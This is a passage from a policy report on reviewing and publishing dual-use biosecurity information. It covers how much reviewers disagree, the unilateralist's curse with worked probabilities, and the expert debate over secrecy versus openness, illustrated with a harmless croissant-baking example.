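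The published account of the board is only a few sentences long and leaves out whether the board asked for any cuts. Other organisers can therefore copy the arrangement without being able to learn from the board's reasoning. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions log their decisions and the reasons for them, and consider publishing anonymised case summaries.

### Do reviewers agree on what is hazardous?

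A form or a board will give consistent decisions only if different reviewers judge the same material alike. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) tested this with 18 people with experience reviewing research for possible misuse and 49 students of synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. The reviewers read background material on up to four real student projects, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, rated each project's risk from 1 to 5, and chose which of eight safety measures they would recommend. Eight to 11 of the experts judged each project.

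The experts disagreed widely. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings were lower than the students' on average (2.32 compared with 2.93) but varied just as much. When asked what share of current synthetic biology research could be open to serious misuse, they gave answers from 3% to 100%.

Two experts who had judged the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight measures, close to the roughly 58% expected if both had picked measures at random at the experts' average rate. Random agreement would be that high because the experts recommended an average of only 2.43 measures per project, so most of it would come from both people leaving a measure out.

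The outcome of a review may therefore depend on who happens to be on the committee. Two of eight experts would have stopped one project, and one of eight would have stopped another. US policy requires review committees to have at least five members. If the eight experts are typical, the chance that a random committee of five includes nobody who would stop the project is:

First project: (1 − 2/8)⁵ ≈ 24%

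Second project: (1 − 1/8)⁵ ≈ 51%

These percentages are rough because they represent only one or two people out of eight. The study probably also overstates disagreement, because the reviewers worked alone, could not question the project teams, and were judging projects the researchers had deliberately chosen as borderline. Even so, disagreement about borderline material matters most, because an organisation has little need for a committee to decide obvious cases.

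The students also rated each project before and after answering the detailed questions, and their average rating barely changed. Forms like RAND's may be better at recording reviewers' judgments than at improving them, though experienced reviewers might respond differently.

Two cases in the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), suggest that the instructions reviewers receive affect how easily they agree. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience described the review of a report on security weaknesses. Reviewers' opinions depended on how much risk each would tolerate, and the most cautious had the most influence because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, said that its reviewers had agreed fairly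 easily. He thought this might be because the company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. The two reviews also covered different material, so these cases cannot establish that the instructions made the difference.

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* similarly recommends that reviewers explain what harm they expect and how it would happen. Their explanations would show whether they disagree about facts or about how much risk is acceptable. But for a hazardous task, a reviewer's explanation could be as sensitive as the material under review, and would then need the same protection.

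### The unilateralist's curse

In Diggans's example, one cautious reviewer could withhold information. But when several people have the same information and any of them can publish it, the least cautious person decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose that publishing something has a true value of V to the world, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero publishes. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, then for a harmful release:

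P(someone publishes) = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50%. The people in this model are not selfish or reckless, and their estimates are correct on average.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when everyone has to agree. The table shows the chance of a mistake for five judges under three rules, with the same errors as before.

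| Rule | Harmful information (V = −1) gets out | Useful information (V = +1) stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone has to agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Majority voting looks excellent here only because the reviewers' errors are assumed to be independent, which is unlikely when they have the same training. A board may also reasonably require more than a bare majority, because publication cannot be undone, while withheld material can still be published later.

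The number of people able to act matters as much as how careful each one is. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) considers one scientist in 100 who pursues research that should be left alone. If each of 100 scientists independently had a 1% chance of pursuing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%.

Difficulty elicitations can have the same problem. Suppose five institutes each ask experts why novices fail at the same hazardous task. Four keep the answers secret and accept less accurate estimates as a result. If the fifth publishes, the information becomes public anyway, and the other four have gained almost nothing by keeping it secret.

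Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, raise their bar for acting alone or defer to the group. Sharing evidence may itself spread the hazard, but raising the bar requires no communication. In one version of their model, the best policy for each of four people is to publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error, rather than zero.

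Deferring to the group works best when there is an accepted rule. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that 32 journal editors urged colleagues in 2003 to withhold data that could help someone develop biological weapons, but also to make sure papers contained enough detail for others to check them. These two aims will often conflict in an elicitation on a hazardous task.

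Deferring to peers has sometimes been a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress came from people who defied their peers, and that Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, if most colleagues with the same access had had a say. They reply that people may remember successful defiance more easily than failed defiance. Their argument also addresses only one source of bias, and a field that is already too timid would not need their correction.

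### What readers and experts lose without the reasons

Withholding reasons makes errors harder to find. In the novice trial, Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the count of workable plans only because they had access to participants' notebooks and conversations with AI models.

Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy may have prolonged a false alarm. Researchers who reported a new toxin left its genetic sequence out of their papers because no treatment for it seemed to exist. This limited how many other groups could work on a treatment and made it harder to check whether the toxin was untreatable. When other laboratories later received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the papers had claimed and that an existing treatment worked.

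Withholding also keeps experts from learning from one another. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a large human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The forecasts were much closer in the second survey, after forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. Either the results or the predictions could have narrowed the range, and people can also converge on a wrong answer.

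The cookery school could measure how much seeing colleagues' reasons improves bakers' estimates. For a harmless task, it would show half of its bakers only their colleagues' estimates and the other half both the estimates and the reasons for them. It would then let everyone revise their own estimates and compare each group's revised estimates with the true success rate.

When experts give estimates without reasons, a well-informed expert can look careless. Suppose four bakers say 40% of beginners will make good croissants, and a fifth says 5% after learning that the test will take place in a heatwave. The median is 40%, and the fifth answer looks like an outlier. If the fifth baker could explain, the others would probably lower their estimates a great deal.

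Readers have a similar difficulty interpreting the published spread. A range from 5% to 40% might mean that the experts were guessing, that they had different evidence, or that they imagined different conditions. Averaging is sensible if they were guessing. But if half were picturing a heatwave and half a cool day, the average describes neither, and readers should use the answers for the weather they expect. Readers of the Lugar survey could not tell which explanation applied, because nobody had recorded why the experts disagreed.

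Organisers can reduce these losses by asking separately for reasons about people and reasons about the procedure. Reasons about people, such as how long a novice would persist or how much money they would have, are usually safe to share and may explain much of the disagreement. Reasons about the procedure need protection, so a few outside specialists could read them, as Rodriguez and colleagues read the notebooks, and publish how many serious errors they found without describing them.

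### The argument over secrecy

Biosecurity specialists disagree about whether their field is too secretive. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, contains the views of 11 of them, all at least mid-career. Four mainly criticised secrecy and four mainly argued for caution, though several saw merit in both positions and the sample was not representative.

One critic struggled even to define the problem they were supposed to work on, because colleagues would not spell it out. Another suspected that other people's accounts of how an attack might happen contained severe mistakes, but said nobody could identify them without more information. This second critic also thought that a few people had gained a great deal of influence by controlling sensitive information, and that they made too many errors on matters others could check to deserve trust on matters others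 could not.

A third critic argued that honest accounts of difficulty deter attackers. Stories about a weapon built in a garage in two months sound inspiring, but the reality would be slow, expensive and likely to end in arrest. This is a good argument for publishing a low overall success rate, but not for publishing a list of obstacles, which would be useful to someone already determined. The deterrent would also disappear if better AI models raised the success rate. If organisers had published only discouraging results, readers could then take silence as a sign that the task had become easier. Organisers should therefore decide whether to publish an overall rate before they know what it is.

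Those who favour caution still accept some disclosure. One said that experts have to talk about threats to get funding for defence, but must not give recipes or very specific ideas. Another was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining how to misuse it. A third worried about drawing attention to a danger at all, noting that even the possibility of an atomic bomb was closely guarded in the early 1940s. A fourth asks whether the recipient can act on information and keep it confidential before sharing it.

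An organisation could share more with colleagues and policymakers, as critics mostly want, while showing less to the public, as advocates of caution mostly want. The two sides disagree more directly about who would benefit from publication. One critic argued that capable attackers can already read the scientific literature and that incapable ones could not use what they learned. Lewis and colleagues think this overlooks the people in between, who could use an insight but would not have reached it themselves. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and estimates of novices' success are among the few sources of evidence on the question.

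Lewis and colleagues also argue against framing the choice as a single scale from openness to secrecy. Most biological information has both good and bad uses, its danger depends on who receives it, and either policy can backfire. Secrecy imposed late can be especially harmful, because a public dispute over whether a result should have been published draws attention to it. They recommend predicting hazards before the work starts, comparing how much the information would help well-meaning and malicious people, and releasing it in the way that gives well-meaning people the greatest advantage.

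For an elicitation, this comparison favours publishing the overall success rate and withholding the rates for each step, as in the croissant example. Written reasons would help both assessors and attackers, but few people need them to check an estimate, so organisers can share them privately with those people.

The approach still depends on someone's judgment of how much each side would gain, and experienced reviewers disagree about such questions. Lewis and colleagues advise leaning towards caution when the size of a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable. At the same workshop as Diggans, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who works on AI models for biology, instead proposed making openness the default, with restrictions only where there is a very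 specific need. The two rules would lead to the same decision about an overall success rate or a table of hazardous steps. They would differ on the many written comments whose danger is unclear, and no study has compared how well the two rules work.
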